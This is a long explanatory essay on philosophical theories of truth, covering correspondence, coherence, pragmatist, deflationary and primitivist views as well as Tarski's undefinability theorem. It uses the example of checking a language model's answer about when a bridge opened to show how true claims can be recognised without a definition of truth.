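# Recognising truth without a definition of truth, and checking what AI systems claim

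## What is truth, and why is there no agreed definition?

In the sense that concerns philosophers, a claim is true when things are as the person making it takes them to be. Plato and Aristotle already tried to make this rough description exact, and later philosophers have proposed several rival definitions without settling on one. The subject borders on logic, the theory of meaning and epistemology, the study of knowledge and of good reasons for belief.

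A small example shows what is in dispute. A woman asks a language model when the old bridge in her town opened. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions. The model outputs "The bridge opened in 1932." She can then ask what would make this sentence true and, as a separate question, how she could find out whether it is.

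### Propositions, beliefs and tests

The words on her screen are an English sentence, but a Norwegian sentence could make the same claim. Philosophers use "proposition" for the content the two sentences share, the thing that is true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* gives a practical reason for applying "true" to propositions and not to strings of words. If Jack likes chocolate and Jill does not, the string "I like chocolate" is true when he says it and false when she does, so the string alone cannot be what is true. Some philosophers still distrust propositions, because they would be abstract objects with no place or date, and because it is often unclear when two sentences express the same one. Little in the bridge case depends on whether we apply "true" to sentences or to propositions.

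To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, and justification is the evidence or reasoning that supports a belief. A belief can be justified but false, or true but unjustified. If a mason carved the wrong year on the bridge's plaque, someone who believes the plaque has a good reason for a false belief, while a visitor who guesses the right year has a true belief and no reason for it.

To answer her first question, the woman needs a definition of truth, which is an account of what it is for a proposition to be true. To answer the other, she needs a criterion of truth, which is a mark or test, possibly fallible, by which she can tell that a proposition is true. A library catalogue, for example, is a criterion for whether the library has a book. It works well, but "the library has this book" does not mean "this book is in the catalogue". If a thief takes the book, the library no longer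 has it, but the catalogue still lists it. The council's archive is related to the bridge in roughly the way the catalogue is related to the book.

What should a definition look like? The logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, proposed a minimum. Any acceptable definition of "true" has to imply that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence of the language. The general pattern, "'p' is true if and only if p", is the T-schema. Here is the instance that matters to the woman:

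"The bridge opened in 1932" is true if and only if the bridge opened in 1932.

The left side is about a sentence and the right side is about a bridge, so this is not as empty as it looks. Tarski did not regard the schema as a definition, because it is only a pattern with a gap in it. He called each instance a partial definition, since it explains the truth of only one sentence. A full definition would have to cover all the instances at once, and a language can have infinitely many sentences.

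Most philosophers have wanted more than that. They want to know what all truths have in common, and the traditional standard for an answer is strict. The philosopher Crispin Wright (1998), in *Truth*, says that the defining phrase must be able to replace "true" wherever the word occurs, and that one must be able to explain the phrase without using the notion of truth. A correct proposal can therefore still fail as a definition.

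People also disagree partly because they are trying to define different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* separates the concept of truth (what a thinker uses in thinking that something is true), the property (what all true propositions share) and the words, such as "true" and "correct". Someone could consistently hold that the concept has no definition but the property has one.

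### Correspondence with the facts

The oldest proposal is that a proposition is true when it fits the way things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces it to Aristotle, who held that people speak truly when they call something so and it is so, or deny that it is so and it isn't. Bertrand Russell gave the modern form in 1912, in which a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. On this view, if the bridge did open in 1932, that fact makes the sentence on the screen true, whatever anyone thinks.

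Wright gives an argument for this picture beyond its being common sense. His example is the proposition that there is no coffee cup on his desk. If someone puts a cup there, the proposition goes from true to false, even though the change is in the cup. So the truth of such a proposition cannot be an internal feature of it, as mass is of a body. It has to involve a relation to something else, in this case a cup, which is not a proposition.

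Correspondence theorists have trouble explaining what "corresponds" and "fact" mean. Older versions of the theory did without facts. They counted a judgment as true if its predicate fitted the object it was about, which works for "the bridge is old" but not for "if the bridge is old, the road is older". Russell and his colleague G. E. Moore brought in facts partly to lift that restriction, but facts are hard to count. It is unclear, for example, whether the bridge's being longer than the tunnel is the same fact as the tunnel's being shorter than the bridge. Critics complain that when correspondence theorists try to say which facts there are, they too often end up with "whatever true propositions correspond to", which makes their definition circular. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that if true statements correspond to anything, they all correspond to the same thing, so correspondence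 could not explain what makes one statement true as opposed to another.

Truths about what does not exist are a further difficulty. *Truth, correspondence theory of* (Rasmussen, 2018) gives the example that there are no hobbits, which is true, yet no piece of reality seems to match it. Russell was willing to accept negative facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory* repeats his account that he "nearly produced a riot" when he suggested this at a Harvard seminar.

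Some defenders respond by developing theories of the structure that a proposition shares with a fact, and some side with Russell on negative facts. Others weaken the claim. They hold that saying "snow is white" corresponds to the facts is only saying that the sentence means that snow is white and that snow is white. This weaker claim is safe, but it leaves out most of what made correspondence a theory. Wright warns against confusing the two. Anyone can gloss "true" as "corresponds to the facts" without committing to a view of what truth is, just as anyone can replace "she did it for John" with "she did it on John's behalf".

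### Coherence with other beliefs

Another worry is that we can never compare a belief directly with a fact. When the woman checks the date against the council minutes, a newspaper and a dated photograph, each source only gives her another belief. The philosophers Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel reasoned this way in the 1930s and concluded that truth must depend on how propositions fit together. On a coherence theory, for a proposition to be true is for it to cohere, or fit together, with the members of a particular set of propositions.

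The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes versions of the theory that differ over what coherence is and which set of propositions a true proposition must cohere with. Consistency with the set is not enough, because two propositions can each be consistent with it and still contradict each other, in which case they cannot both be true. Coherentists therefore require that members of the set entail the proposition, or that the proposition and members of the set help to explain one another. The proposed sets range from the largest consistent body of beliefs that people now hold, through what people would believe at some limit of inquiry, to the beliefs of an all-knowing being.

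Brand Blanshard argued for the coherence theory in 1939 from the way people test beliefs. He held that coherence is the test of truth. If truth were correspondence, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match reality, and coherence would then be no test. He concluded that truth itself is coherence. The argument needs the test to be infallible, but Nicholas Rescher replied that a test can be good without being infallible. The argument about access has a similar gap, since a proposition might correspond to reality even if nobody can know that it does.

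Russell's objection to the coherence theory is that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder", which nobody takes to be true, coheres well with some suitably chosen set of propositions. Coherentists can fairly answer that the set must consist of propositions people believe, which rules out one chosen to fit that sentence. Another objection is that human beliefs will never settle some questions. Austen either wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or did not, and presumably nothing anyone believes will ever settle which. Coherentists who take an all-knowing being's beliefs as their standard avoid this difficulty. Others reply that the objection begs the question by assuming there is a truth here.

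Colin McGinn raises what seems to be the most damaging objection, using only the T-schema. Suppose "snow falls from the sky" is true if and only if the belief that it does coheres with other beliefs. By the T-schema, the sentence is also true if and only if snow falls from the sky. It follows that snow falls from the sky if and only if a certain belief coheres with others. The same goes for the bridge. A coherentist can reply that "if and only if" leaves open which side depends on which. But the theory still ties the date of an opening ceremony very closely to what somebody believes about it, and few people other than idealists (philosophers who hold that reality is in some way mental) want to accept that.

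### Usefulness and ideal inquiry

The pragmatists, above all William James and C. S. Peirce, approached truth by asking what beliefs do for the people who hold them. James sometimes wrote as if the truth were simply whatever is useful to believe. This fails as a definition because, as Russell explained, some false beliefs are useful, some true ones are useless, and a belief can be useful to one person but not to another. A tour guide may benefit from believing that a bridge opened in 1932 when it opened in 1931. The definition also seems to get the order of explanation backwards, since my belief that there is a chair behind me is useful when I sit down because the chair is there. James protested that he had meant nothing so crude, and a more charitable reading is that he was explaining why people care about truth.

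Peirce's own suggestion, that true beliefs are those on which investigators would settle at the end of inquiry, has lasted better. Hilary Putnam later defended a related view, on which a true proposition is one that people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. Such accounts are called epistemic because they explain truth through justification. They make clear why evidence should be a guide to truth, and they leave no room for truths beyond all possible evidence. Putnam's view requires ideal conditions because people are often justified and wrong under ordinary ones. Ordinary justification also differs from truth under negation. Having no evidence that there is a monster in Loch Ness is not the same as having evidence that there is none, whereas if "there is a monster in Loch Ness" is not true, one would normally conclude that its negation is.

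The idealising clause creates its own problems. In 1982 Alvin Plantinga raised the example of the thought that conditions are not ideal. This thought is plainly true, but under the definition it is true only if ideal thinkers in ideal conditions would believe it. Those thinkers would reject it, because they would see that their conditions were ideal. The definition therefore counts a true thought as untrue, and Wright treats the example as typical of the problems with such definitions.

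A proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963 is a problem for any view on which every truth is one that somebody could know. Suppose that a proposition p is true and nobody ever knows it. Then "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is also true, but nobody could know it, because anyone who did would know p, and that would make the second half false. Anyone who holds that every truth is knowable must therefore accept that no truth stays unknown forever, which hardly anyone believes. Putnam eventually gave up defining truth as ideal justification and settled for the weaker claim that the two depend on each other.

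### Nothing to define, or nothing to define it with

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, deflationists such as Frank Ramsey, A. J. Ayer and, more recently, Paul Horwich think all the accounts so far make the same mistake of assuming that truth has a nature for philosophers to discover. On their view, to call it true that the bridge opened in 1932 is just to assert that the bridge opened in 1932. Someone who accepts the instances of the T-schema, or their counterparts for propositions, understands the word "true" about as well as anyone can.

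On this account, the word "true" is useful mostly because people want to endorse claims without repeating them. Someone who says "Everything the engineer said at the inquest is true" endorses all of the engineer's testimony, even if she can't remember any of it. A great advantage of this account is that it assumes so little. Its defenders don't have to count peculiar facts, specify a set of propositions that true claims must fit, or explain a relation of correspondence.

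Deflationists have trouble with a different kind of generalisation, such as the law that exactly one of any two contradictory sentences is true. From the instances of the T-schema, we can prove this for any particular pair, such as the bridge sentence and its negation. But a proof uses only finitely many instances, so we can't prove the law itself from them. Deflationists can add general principles to the instances, but critics then ask whether the account is still as thin as intended. Wright, who calls deflationism "more of a 'tendency' than a definite philosophical position", thinks that no stable view can ultimately avoid giving correspondence at least some scope.

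Primitivists agree with deflationists that the search for a definition of truth is hopeless, but for a different reason. They hold that truth is real but too basic to analyse. Moore took this view in 1899 and Russell in 1904, when he compared true and false propositions to red and white roses. Both adopted the correspondence theory within about a dozen years. The logician Gottlob Frege never gave up the primitivist view, arguing that anyone applying a definition of truth would have to ask whether it was true that the defining feature was present, and so would already need the concept of truth.

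The best-known later statement is Davidson's essay "The Folly of Trying to Define Truth" (1996). Davidson argued that philosophers single out truth, knowledge, cause and the good because these are the most elementary concepts people have, so there is no reason to expect simpler ones underneath. Of truth, he wrote that "we cannot hope to underpin it with something more transparent or easier to grasp." He proposed instead to trace the connections between truth and other concepts, chiefly meaning. He built an influential theory of language on the idea that to know what a speaker means by a sentence is, roughly, to know under what conditions it would be true.

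The view that truth cannot be defined would explain why every definition so far has failed. Russell gave three reasons for abandoning this view, and the one that still troubles philosophers is that it left the difference between truth and falsehood a mystery. This complaint is not very strong if the view is only about the concept of truth. As Wright points out, the concept red may have no definition either, and philosophers still argue profitably about whether colours depend on the people who see them. The complaint is stronger against someone who also takes the property of truth to be basic, since she cannot explain further why putting a cup on a desk makes it true that a cup is there.

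### Tarski's definition and its limit

Davidson believed that a mathematical result supported his view, and wrote that Tarski had proved truth indefinable. Yet Tarski also showed how to define truth. Both descriptions are partly right, and explaining why takes a little mathematics.

Tarski worked with formal languages, whose sentences and rules of proof can be specified exactly. He distinguished the object language, whose sentences are being discussed, from the metalanguage, which is used to discuss them and to state the definition of truth. The metalanguage has to include the object language or a translation of it, along with a name for each sentence of the object language.

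If the object language had only finitely many sentences, one could define truth by listing the true ones. For an infinite language, the natural approach is to start with simple sentences and work up to the ones built from them: "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true. This method fails for sentences with words like "every". In a toy language for talking about bridges, the sentence "For every x, x is old or x opened in 1932" is built from "x is old" and "x opened in 1932". These parts are neither true nor false, because "x" does not stand for any particular bridge.

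So Tarski first defined a different notion, satisfaction, which holds between objects and expressions with gaps like "x is old". In the toy language the clauses run as follows:

- An object satisfies "x opened in 1932" if and only if that object opened in 1932, and similarly for the other simple expressions.
- An object satisfies "F or G" if and only if it satisfies F or satisfies G.
- An object satisfies "not F" if and only if it does not satisfy F.
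- "For every x, F" holds if and only if every object satisfies F.

Expressions with several variables need assignments, which give each variable an object, instead of single objects. A complete sentence has no variables left to fill, so the choice of object makes no difference to it, and either all objects satisfy it or none do. Tarski called a sentence true if all objects satisfy it, and false otherwise. The clauses define satisfaction for long expressions in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, which is not yet a definition in the strict sense. But one can prove that exactly one relation meets all the clauses, and define satisfaction as that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* goes through this step in detail.

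The resulting definition implies every instance of the T-schema for the language. It also implies general laws, including the one about contradictory sentences, which the instances alone do not imply. The definition alone cannot tell us which bridges opened in 1932, because its first clause uses the words "opened in 1932", and anyone who wants to apply it must understand them and go and look. The definition also covers only one language, and Tarski never offered a single definition for all languages.

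The limit appears when someone tries to give the definition inside the object language. Suppose the only sentence on a blackboard is "The sentence on this blackboard is not true." If it is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. This is the ancient liar paradox, which Tarski turned into a proof. Let L be a language that has the ordinary laws of logic and can describe its own sentences. (Elementary arithmetic is enough, because one can number the sentences and talk about the numbers.) Suppose L contains a predicate True that applies to exactly the true sentences of L.

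1. Then every instance of the T-schema holds in L: for any sentence S, True("S") if and only if S.
2. Because L can describe its own sentences, one can construct in it a sentence, call it K, that is equivalent to "not True('K')". This K does the job of the sentence on the blackboard.
3. Apply step 1 to K: True("K") if and only if K.
4. Replace K on the right by its equivalent from step 2: True("K") if and only if not True("K").

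That is a contradiction, so L contains no such predicate.

The theorem shows that a sufficiently rich language with ordinary logic cannot contain a predicate that applies to all and only its own true sentences. Defining truth for a language L requires a metalanguage that is, in Tarski's phrase, "essentially richer" than L, and with such a metalanguage the definition is possible. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a still richer one, and so on. This limit affects mathematics in practice. Most mathematicians treat standard set theory as the test of a correct proof, but a full definition of truth for set theory cannot be given within set theory, and they usually give it informally, in English.

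Several approaches remain possible. One can leave "true" undefined, add it to a language as a new term, and lay down axioms for it. Tarski found nothing essentially wrong with this. One can also use partial truth predicates. Azriel Levy showed that set theory contains a series of these, each correct for sentences up to a certain complexity. Every sentence of set theory is equivalent to one that some predicate in the series covers, but no single predicate covers them all. Weaker languages sometimes allow far more. For the elementary theory of the real numbers, Tarski found a definition of truth that is also an infallible criterion, because it is an algorithm that sorts the true sentences from the false.

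The theorem also doesn't show what Davidson wanted it to show. It concerns predicates in formal languages of a specified kind, not the concept of truth that English or Chinese speakers have. Tarski himself thought that the question of whether everyday language is consistent has no exact meaning, because nobody can specify exactly which expressions are its sentences and which of those one may assert. Primitivism may be right, but it needs other support.

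Tarski did not think that he had won the philosophers' argument either. Many readers take his theory to be a version of correspondence, and he did mean to do justice to Aristotle's formula. But he refused to call his conception the "right" one, and said he did not understand what was at stake in such disputes. He thought that people use one word for several notions, and should clarify each one and give it its own name. He added that he would not feel hurt if a world congress of truth theorists voted to keep "true" for some other notion and call his "frue".

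### How philosophers divide

In October and November 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers put 100 questions to philosophers around the world who publish in English, for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of those invited, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy behind the project, describes this survey as its most recent. One question was "Truth: correspondence, deflationary, or epistemic?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it, and could choose more than one.

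| Answer | Accept or lean toward it | Choose it and no other |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 51.4% | 48.3% |
| Deflationary | 24.5% | 22.2% |
| Epistemic | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| Other | 16.8% | |

Correspondence is well ahead, but about half the respondents did not endorse it. The figures are also less precise than their decimals imply, because fewer than a quarter of the people invited took part. The listed answers did not include coherence or primitivism, and 26 respondents wrote in pragmatism. The question also doesn't specify whether it is about the concept of truth or the property, and people who believe in a realm of facts and people who meant only the harmless gloss could both have chosen "correspondence".

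Despite their disagreements, nearly all of these philosophers accept the ordinary instances of the T-schema. A correspondence theorist thinks that the right-hand side of an instance refers to a fact, and a deflationist thinks that there is little more to truth than the instances. Primitivists can accept them as truths about something they cannot define. McGinn even uses one to argue against the coherentists, and expects them to accept it. The exceptions are odd cases such as the sentence on the blackboard, which Saul Kripke thinks expresses no proposition. Some philosophers would add sentences that nobody could ever verify.

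"The bridge opened in 1932" is an ordinary case. Whichever account of truth the woman prefers, she can accept that the sentence is true if and only if the bridge opened in 1932, so she has to find out when the bridge opened.

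## Can true claims be recognised without a definition?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer, and he is certain that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is, wanting a general account he can use to judge whether any action is pious. In *Meno*, Socrates adds that he cannot know what qualities virtue has without knowing what virtue is, just as nobody could know that Meno is handsome without knowing who Meno is. Scholars call this demand the priority of definition. Philosophers have not agreed on what truth is, so if the demand holds for truth, the woman who asked about the bridge could not know that "The bridge opened in 1932" is true, even with the council's minutes open in front of her.

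The demand for a definition makes some sense. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father. Socrates points out that people can settle a disagreement about number by counting and one about weight by using scales, but they have no comparable way to settle a disagreement about what is just. A definition of piety might have given Euthyphro's family a way to settle theirs.

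In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach called the demand for definitions the Socratic fallacy. He objected that people know many things without being able to define the words they use to state them. A child can know that there is a table in the kitchen without being able to define "table". Geach added that examples often explain a word better than a formal definition does. Scholars still argue about whether Plato's Socrates committed the fallacy. Some think he required definitions only for expert knowledge and accepted that people could hold ordinary true beliefs without them.

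Socrates' own practice fits badly with the strict version. In the *Republic* he rejects defining justice as returning what one has borrowed, because it would be wrong to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. He and his companions have to recognise that this would be wrong before they have a definition of justice. Philosophers test definitions of truth in the same way. Russell's objection to the coherence theory works only because everybody already recognises "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" as false. If we needed a definition before we could recognise any truth or falsehood, we could never test a proposed definition of truth, and the search that Socrates recommends could not begin.

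### What a word means and how to test for it

Geach's objection shows that the strict demand is too strong, but it does not explain how someone can grasp what truth is and still lack a test for it. The logician Rudolf Carnap, in *Truth and Confirmation*, a 1936 paper that he later revised for publication in English, had already given an explanation. He compared four sentences, which in slightly shortened form are:

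1. This is alcohol.
2. The sentence "This is alcohol" is true.
3. X knows that this is alcohol.
4. X knows that the sentence "This is alcohol" is true.

Sentences 1 and 2 entail each other, as the T-schema requires, and so do 3 and 4. But 1 and 3 differ, because a vessel can contain alcohol without X knowing it. Sentences 2 and 3 therefore differ too, so a sentence being true is not the same as somebody knowing that it is true. Carnap thought this distinction rather obvious but often overlooked. He also complained that Peirce, Neurath and several others had missed the equivalence of 1 and 2, and he traced many misunderstandings about truth to that oversight.

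He mentioned two problems with using "true" to mean "confirmed", that is, well supported by evidence. First, confirmation needs a date, because observations may support a statement this year that nothing supported last year, whereas truth needs no date if the statement makes clear what time it is about. Second, the law that either a statement or its negation is true would no longer hold, because for most statements nobody has confirmed either.

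Carnap defended the concept of truth for empirical statements, though he agreed that nobody can ever be absolutely certain that such a statement is true. Some of his contemporaries wanted to give up the concept for that reason. Carnap replied that their inference depends on a further principle, that a term is legitimate only if we can decide with certainty whether it applies. By that principle chemists would also have to give up the word "alcohol", because nobody can decide with absolute certainty whether the liquid in a vessel is alcohol. A more reasonable principle requires only that observations can support applying the term to some degree. "True" meets this requirement, because whatever supports "This is alcohol" supports the claim that this sentence is true to exactly the same degree.

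The philosopher Karl Popper drew a similar distinction in a 1961 addendum to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought that Pilate's question "What is truth?" has a simple answer: a statement is true if and only if it corresponds to the facts. This defines "true" but gives no way of finding out which statements are true. Popper saw nothing odd in that, and compared it to medicine. A doctor may know what she means by "tuberculosis" and still fail to recognise some cases. Around 1900, doctors knew that the word meant a lung infection caused by a certain microbe, but they had no set of tests that came close to settling every case.

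Popper was arguing against relativists, who, as he understood them, claim that the choice between competing theories is arbitrary, either because there is no objective truth or because nobody can choose rationally between them. According to *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), a summary of the addendum, he held that inquiry can go on without a criterion of truth, and that assuming there must be one leads to insoluble problems. In a later book, which The Marginalian (2017) quotes, he wrote that truth and certainty "must be sharply distinguished."

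The medical comparison is good, but it makes definitions of truth seem a little more useful than they are. Someone who knows that tuberculosis is a bacterial infection knows what to look for under a microscope, so the definition helps to design the test. Knowing that a true claim "corresponds to the facts" doesn't help the woman work out what to look for. The T-schema does let her replace the question of whether a claim is true with a question about the claim's subject.

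### From "is it true?" to "did it happen?"

Suppose someone asks whether the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" is true. By the T-schema, it is true if and only if the bridge opened in 1932. Since she knows this, she should give both claims the same probability. If a newspaper report raises the probability that the bridge opened in 1932 from a half to nine-tenths, it raises the probability that the sentence is true by the same amount. Once she has investigated when the bridge opened, she doesn't need to investigate separately whether the sentence is true. People seem to reason this way without instruction. Carnap mentions that the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, who had doubts about the equivalence, found that people treated such claims as equivalent in 90 per cent of the cases he examined.

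There are two complications. First, the woman has to understand the sentence, so if it were in Norwegian she would need a dictionary as well as an archive. Second, some claims about truth do not give a particular sentence to check in their place. If someone tells her that everything the engineer said at the inquest is true, she must first find out what he said, and then she can check each statement by whatever means suit it.

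For this reason Carnap thought that a definition of truth can yield only a trivial criterion. To test whether "snow is white" is true, we check whether snow is white. How people actually test statements is a matter of scientific method, in which he distinguished two operations. The first is to confront a statement with observation. If I see a key on my desk, for example, I accept "There is a key on my desk." The second is to confront it with statements accepted earlier. If they conflict, I have to give up either the new statement or one of the old ones, and rules of method have to determine which.

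The operation with the key is also a reply to Neurath's worry that we can only ever compare beliefs with other beliefs. Carnap disliked the word "comparison", because a sentence and a desk do not resemble each other in any interesting way. But he thought that people can certainly look to see whether things are as a sentence describes them, and that confirmation would be impossible otherwise. He added that the rules for doing so come from the definition of truth, for example the rule that someone who sees a key may accept the statement that there is a key. But a child who has learned to use the word "key" already follows that rule without a theory of truth.

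### Moore's recognition and Frege's treadmill

Moore had gone further in 1899, when he still thought truth was indefinable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on primitivism quotes his view that what makes a proposition true "cannot be further defined, but must be immediately recognised." He thought a proposition was a set of concepts related to each other, and that the nature of this relation made the proposition true or false. One of his reasons was that "2 + 2 = 4" is true even though, in his opinion, it has no relation to anything in reality. Descartes wrote in 1639 that truth is so clear a notion that nobody can be ignorant of it.

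Moore may well be right that people grasp what truth is without an explanation, as they grasp what red is. The claim that they can recognise which propositions are true just by considering them is much bolder. That might work for "2 + 2 = 4", but nobody can tell whether a bridge opened in 1932 just by considering the proposition that it did. Even a proposition that strikes us as plainly true can be false. Popper accepted that people have a kind of intellectual intuition that makes them feel they see the truth. He thought it in a way indispensable, but warned that it often leads us badly astray.

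The Han-dynasty philosopher Wang Chong (first century CE) is a better example of someone who managed without a definition. He wrote the *Lunheng* to separate truth from popular falsehood, and he blamed the success of falsehoods partly on flowery writing that stirs up strong feelings. He used three pairs of terms for truth and falsehood and never defined any of them. Lajos Brons once took this as a sign that Wang thought truth indefinable. Alexus McLeod objected that early Chinese philosophers seldom defined their central terms and explained them through cases instead, and Brons later granted that the evidence was too weak. Whatever Wang's theory was, he argued about what was true without defining truth.

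Frege thought that a definition of truth would not help anyone recognise truths in any case. In an essay that he probably wrote in 1897, he compared a person who tries to apply such a definition to a man on a treadmill, whose every step gives way and drops him back where he was. He developed the argument in "The Thought" (1918–19), though he set it out so briefly that scholars disagree about how it goes. On one reading, the steps are these:

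1. Suppose that to be true is to have some feature C, such as corresponding to a fact.
2. Then to find out whether a proposition p is true, one must first find out whether p has C.
3. To find out whether anything has any feature, one must first find out whether it is true that it has the feature.
4. So before finding out whether p has C, one must find out whether it is true that p has C.
5. By step 2, one must therefore first find out whether the proposition that p has C itself has C. By step 3, this requires another inquiry into truth beforehand, and so on without end.
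6. Nobody can complete infinitely many inquiries, yet people do sometimes find out that a proposition is true.
7. So truth cannot be defined as having C.

Other scholars think Frege was objecting to circularity. On their reading, the problem is already present at step 4, because anyone applying the definition must use the concept of truth, and so cannot get an independent verdict from the definition.

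Step 3 is the weak point on both readings. To find out whether a bridge is made of iron, I look at the bridge, without first settling a question about a proposition. Similarly, if truth is correspondence, then to find out whether p is true I need to know which proposition p is, what correspondence and facts are, and whether p corresponds to a fact. If p corresponds to a fact, then it is also true that p corresponds to a fact. These two claims are logically equivalent, but it does not follow that I must establish one before the other.

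Step 3 also proves too much, because it applies even when the feature is truth itself, left undefined. To find out whether p is true, one would first have to find out whether it is true that p is true, and before that whether it is true that it is true that p is true, and so on. If this regress were a real obstacle, nobody could recognise any truth, whether or not they think truth can be defined.

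An endless series of claims remains, but it is harmless because they are all true if the first one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the coherence theory makes the same point about the series that coherence and correspondence each generate. So Frege did not show that truth is indefinable, but he was right that a definition of truth is a poor tool for discovering truths. To apply one, a person must already be able to find out whether something is so, such as whether a certain fact exists, and she could have used that ability to investigate the bridge directly.

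### Does the test have to match the definition?

Blanshard argued for the coherence theory on the grounds that the test of truth also shows what truth is. If he was right, anyone who relies on a test has already chosen a definition, perhaps without noticing. Rescher objected that this argument works only if coherence is an infallible test. In his 1973 book on the coherence theory, he distinguished criteria that guarantee truth from criteria that only give us a good reason to accept a claim. A criterion of the second kind can sometimes be wrong, so it cannot be what truth consists in. Most of the tests that people use, including checking archives, are of this kind.

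Even an infallible test would not be enough for Blanshard. If a library's staff updated the catalogue instantly and never made a mistake, the catalogue would list exactly the books the library has. But a book would still be in the library because it is on a shelf, and the catalogue would list it for that reason. In the same way, an all-knowing being's beliefs would match the truth, but this would not settle whether things are true because the being believes them or the being believes them because they are true.

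Still, Blanshard was right that if truth depends on how beliefs relate to the world, it is not obvious why their relations to one another should be a guide to it. Rescher came to take this problem seriously. In "Truth as Ideal Coherence" (1985), he required any criterion to be suitably connected with what it is used to identify. He tried to connect coherence with truth by arguing that the true propositions are those that would cohere best with a perfect body of data. On this view, the coherence we can check is an imperfect version of an ideal coherence that coincides with truth.

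The requirement seems right, but a connection can take forms other than a definition. A mercury thermometer is a good test of temperature because mercury expands when it warms up, even though temperature is not the height of a column of mercury. An archive is a good test of when a bridge opened if clerks who attended the ceremony wrote down the date. These connections are causal, and people can rely on them whether they favour a correspondence theory of truth, a deflationary one or none.

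Coherence can be useful in a similar way if enough of the beliefs we are comparing came from contact with the things they are about. A good novel is also coherent, but that does not make it a reliable source for the date a bridge was built. Carnap's account of testing fits this view. He considered confrontation with observation the more important operation, and confrontation with accepted statements an auxiliary one that serves mostly to weed out what does not fit. It is a separate and harder question whether we can show that a test has the right connection to the truth without relying on that same test.

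### Could one test work for every subject?

The woman uses an archive for her bridge, and a chemist uses other methods for a liquid. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that there can be no general and certain criterion for recognising truths on every subject, though he accepted that truth is the agreement of knowledge with its object.

Kant argued that a general criterion of truth would have to apply to all claims, so it would have to ignore the differences between their objects. But whether a claim is true depends on whether it agrees with its own particular object, and a claim about one thing can be false even if the same description fits something else. The criterion would therefore have to ignore what makes a claim true or false. Kant thought it absurd even to ask for one, and compared the person who asks and the person who tries to answer to one man milking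 a billy goat while another holds a sieve underneath. He did allow a general formal criterion, agreement with the laws of logic, which rules out contradictions but not false claims that are consistent.

Wright's coffee cup example supports Kant. A test that examined only the proposition that there is no cup on the desk would give the same verdict before and after somebody put one there, so it would be wrong at least once. The argument is less effective against tests that look beyond the proposition. "Ask someone who knows everything" would be a perfectly general test if such a person existed. But Kant does rule out a test that needs no information about the subject, whether the tester gathers that information or somebody else already has.

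Mathematics might seem to be an exception, because mathematicians can check a proof without observing anything. The language of elementary arithmetic can express claims about the whole numbers using addition, multiplication and words such as "not", "and" and "every". A mechanical procedure is sound if it outputs only true sentences of this language. Could a sound procedure with no time limit eventually output every true sentence?

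Tarski's theorem shows that no mechanical procedure can output all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else. The sentences of arithmetic can be numbered, and arithmetic can describe any mechanical procedure, so for each procedure there is an arithmetical formula that is true of a number n exactly when the procedure outputs sentence number n. If some procedure output all the truths and nothing else, its formula would be true of exactly the numbers of the true sentences. The formula would then define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski showed to be impossible. So every procedure that outputs only truths misses some of them. Kurt Gödel had published a closely related result in 1931, that any consistent system of axioms of a suitable kind leaves some sentences of arithmetic neither provable nor refutable.

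One procedure may output a truth of arithmetic that another misses, so the limits of each procedure don't show that some particular truth is beyond all possible proof. Nor do they show that arithmetical truth is obscure. Mathematicians understood Fermat's Last Theorem for about 350 years before Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and they could hardly have searched so long without knowing what they were trying to prove.

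Narrower subjects can have a mechanical test for truth, such as Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found another for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. His method determines whether any sentence in that language is true in a finite number of steps. But in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that the number of steps any such method needs can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence, so no computer can decide some fairly short sentences in practice.

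### When the definition changes the evidence

The choice between theories of truth makes no difference to what the woman should look up about the bridge, but it does make a difference in some disputes. A clear example from mathematics is the claim that there are irrational numbers a and b such that a raised to the power b is rational. (A number is rational if it is a fraction of whole numbers.) A well-known proof starts from the number r, which is √2 raised to the power √2. If r is rational, then a and b can both be √2. If r is irrational, then a can be r and b can be √2, because r raised to the power √2 is 2.

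Most mathematicians accept this proof, but intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, do not. They hold that a mathematical statement is true only if we have a proof of it, and that to prove something exists we must be able to produce it. This proof assumes that r is either rational or irrational without proving either, and it doesn't establish which pair is the right one. Intuitionists can accept other proofs that do produce a definite pair. Whether this proof is conclusive therefore depends on one's view of truth.

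The continuum hypothesis is a harder case. It states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it either. Someone who equates mathematical truth with provability from those axioms can stop looking for an answer, since neither the hypothesis nor its negation is true in that sense. Gödel kept looking for evidence because he believed that the hypothesis is about a reality that the axioms describe only in part. He suggested that mathematicians could come to accept a new axiom because of its fruitful consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. Someone who equates truth with provability from the present axioms could treat such consequences as a reason to adopt a different system, but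 not as evidence that the hypothesis had been true all along.

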